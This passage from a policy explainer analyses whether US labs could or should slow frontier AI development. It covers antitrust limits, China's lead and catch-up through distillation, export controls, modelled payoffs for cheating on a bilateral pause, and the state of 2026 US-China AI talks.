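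The model exaggerates this response because it leaves out revenue from customers during the takeoff period. With no revenue to lose, labs in the model use 25% of their compute for safety and 75% for capabilities, leaving none for customers. The AI Futures Project's proposed rule would also prevent this split by reserving 70% of compute for customers.

Complete and immediate publication of capabilities findings would slow the labs as much as the common rule does. Every finding would advance all three labs at once, so nobody could get ahead. Each lab's research would also add to the danger from all three, so a lab would take the whole increase into account. Real publication is less effective for several reasons:

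- A lab that publishes late has a head start until it does.
- Labs can keep their most valuable research private.
- Foreign rivals can read the findings too.

The last of these is risky for one country to adopt alone, because the country's published research could help capabilities research abroad.

### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise by several labs to delay better products could look like a promise by manufacturers to limit output, and a good motive may not protect the labs. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that forbade its members to bid against each other on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger.

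There is also good reason to be suspicious of such agreements. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American car makers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. The companies settled without admitting guilt. AI labs could similarly use a meeting about safety to avoid competing on safeguards.

Cooperation on research or technical standards is easier to defend under antitrust law. Gan cites Justice Department guidance under which officials weigh the benefits of qualifying joint research and standard-setting against the harm to competition. He suggests treating limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim an antitrust exemption would be harmless. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that even the regular meetings planned under the White House Accord may raise antitrust concerns.

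A binding law would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because labs that obey the same rule haven't made an agreement with each other. Congress could also exempt a narrow agreement between labs. The Defense Production Act already lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it this way for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic.

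### Would American restraint hand the lead to China?

A law that slowed every American lab equally would still leave foreign labs free to continue, which is one reason Amodei rejects a pause. If China built powerful AI while American labs waited, the United States would lose military and economic power and have less influence over how safely anyone develops AI.

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. Such estimates compare released models, so they can miss differences between the models each country's labs use internally.

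The AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Chinese companies learn from American algorithms and use distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of distilling its models through fraudulent accounts, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping them. If American models stopped improving, Chinese companies would have less and less left to copy.

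For example, suppose a rival is 6 units behind and advances by 1 unit a month, which includes 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from copying. When the leader stops, the amount it copies each month shrinks in proportion to the remaining gap. With 3 units left to go, the rival advances by only 0.6 units a month. It catches up after

ln(1 + 0.8/0.2) / (0.8/6) = 12 months

instead of six. If it copied nothing and did all its own research at the same steady pace, it would need only six.

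The one-year estimate therefore depends on how much China copies. Gan calculates that copying must account for 58% of China's progress if the lead is eight months, 80% if it is six, and 94% if it is four. Nobody has measured this share. Gan takes both the lead and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, so his results don't confirm either one.

An American slowdown could even lengthen the country's lead over China if labs used the time to improve their security. American labs can't yet reliably stop a determined government from stealing their models, so if a lab races to build a superhuman model, China may steal it soon afterwards. The AI Futures Project also hopes that China would slow down too, out of concern for its own safety. If it didn't, the United States could speed up again before losing its lead.

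### How a slowdown at home can raise the risk worldwide

Even if the leading country keeps its lead, its rival's models can still cause a catastrophe. Gan models a rival that is six months behind, never slows down and builds up safety knowledge half as fast. The first results column applies if the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country completes the takeoff period, for example because its AI can defend against the other's. The second applies if each country remains dangerous until it completes the period itself.

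| Leading country's policy | Worldwide risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Worldwide risk if both must finish |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with more safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute for capabilities, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Only older models may do AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 99% |

The last two policies reduce the danger from the leading country's own labs when there is no rival. With a rival, they raise the worldwide risk in the first column, because most of the delay they cause comes late in the takeoff period. That gives the rival time to nearly catch up, so two countries run highly dangerous models for longer. Limits on how labs use compute spread the delay more evenly.

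In this model, a leading country can't pause for much longer than 12 months, because by then the rival has caught up. It also can't follow the slow pace that would be best for its labs if they had no foreign competitors, because the rival would overtake them after about 14 months. To stay ahead until the end, the labs must use at least 0.85% of their compute for capabilities research.

Sharing safety research with the rival can help more than extending the pause. If both countries must finish before the danger ends, the 12-month pause leaves a 94% risk. The risk falls to 47% if the rival adopts half of the leader's safety progress. The leader can publish safeguards and test methods without publishing ways to make models more capable, except when the same finding improves both safety and capabilities.

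### Rival subsidies and research that moves abroad

Governments that want to catch up can subsidise the research that another country restricts. China set up a 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) AI investment fund in 2025. The Financial Times reported the same year that some Chinese provinces were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. Part of that subsidy only offset the chips' higher power use.

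In the example above, the rival would catch up about half a month sooner if it increased its own research by 10%. If it doubled its research, it would catch up in about eight months instead of 12. A subsidy may have to be very large to double the rival's research, because chips and researchers are scarce and much of the money would go to higher prices and salaries.

American labs could also move their work abroad. Researchers can move more easily than data centres, and many already have ties to other countries. The research group MacroPolo estimated that 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China. A rule that shifted researchers into safety work would give them less reason to leave than one that eliminated their jobs.

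American tax law already discourages moving research abroad. Companies must spread the deduction for foreign research over fifteen years, which costs them about $85 million for every $1 billion of research at an 8% discount rate, and foreign research doesn't qualify for the research credit. A lab that expected to fall behind at home might still pay that, so an American pacing law would have to cover American companies wherever they train their models. Investors could still put their money into foreign competitors.

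### Slowing a rival with export controls

The United States can also try to slow China by restricting the chips it can use. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. China threatened countermeasures. The policy may not last, because Trump has suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once better ones exist.

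Chip controls mainly limit a rival's own research. Slowing the spread of algorithms can gain the leader more time than chip controls do, as the previous section explained, and in Gan's model it also reduces the risk more. Halving the growth of the rival's research capacity lowers the worldwide risk by 4.8 percentage points if the leader uses the extra time for a longer pause, while halving the rate at which the rival absorbs the leader's algorithms lowers it by 11.2 points. Protecting models and algorithms from theft may therefore be worth more than further chip controls, unless it costs much more.

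A government can also restrict access to the models themselves. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Such an order makes distillation harder, but it also shuts out foreign safety researchers, including those in allied countries. Licensed access for safety work would avoid some of that damage.

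Controls can strain relations with a country that would have to cooperate in a longer slowdown. Amodei wants to keep the controls while seeking a safety agreement with China. A wider lead would give the United States more time to respond if China broke an agreement, but China may be less willing to accept limits that preserve its disadvantage.

### How long could an agreement last?

In Gan's model, a 12-month pause by both countries lowers the worldwide risk from 80% to 27%. A 24-month pause lowers it to 7%, and a 36-month pause to about 2%. The last two figures depend heavily on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger. Without that assumption, a 24-month pause leaves a risk of 79%.

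Each country might still cheat. Gan assigns illustrative values to the outcomes. Both countries get 2.5 points if they keep to the pause and 1 if they race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time. If the other country does discover the cheating in time, it resumes its own research, and the cheater gets 1. With a 32% chance of timely discovery, cheating brings on average

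0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 = 2.5

points, the same as keeping the agreement. Inspectors therefore don't need to be certain of catching a cheater to deter one. But if a country cheated anyway, it would succeed about two times in three.

Cheating gets harder to deter the longer a pause lasts, because both countries keep adding compute. If the country that is behind starts cheating later, it has more chips and catches up faster, so inspectors have less time to detect it.

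| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up by cheating | Value of the agreement to each country after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

After about 19 months, the agreement is worth less to each country than the 1 point it would get from racing, so neither would continue. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months. If the countries also commit to equal safety research and verify it, the agreement lasts more than 25 months at the original monitoring cost. If a country needs two months to restart its labs after discovering cheating, the agreement lasts only 11 months.

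Two nearly equal countries have even less time to respond. If a rival is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and doesn't need to copy it, the rival catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring such a rival takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which costs more than the agreement is worth.

These dates depend on invented payoffs. With the risks from Gan's own takeoff scenario, the agreement works only between months 6 and 10. Before month 6, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart wouldn't deter the follower. The more reliable result is that a pause becomes harder to enforce as compute grows. Limiting compute growth as well would slow this process and reduce the overhang.

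The five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's international plan would be much longer than any of the agreements above. Each side would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and labs could train models only in audited facilities. Hidden data centres would be the main weakness. In arms control, inspections that reveal cheating can also reveal military secrets, a problem that Gan's model leaves out.

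### Where the talks between the United States and China stand

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks about AI and to create a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the talks would take place by November. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called them an AI dialogue, according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

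Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could help safety researchers in both countries without requiring either country to slow down.

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and not to let AI carry out major military actions by itself (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Chinese state media reported that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. Disputes over chips remained unresolved.

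Neither the US nor the Chinese government has announced any limit on capabilities research. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that on the day Trump met Xi, he told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. Xi has called for more international cooperation, but also for wider use of open-source AI, which would spread capabilities faster.

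The Institute for Progress recommends using the talks to write joint guidelines for periods of rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify an agreement. Neither government would have to accept a slowdown first. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
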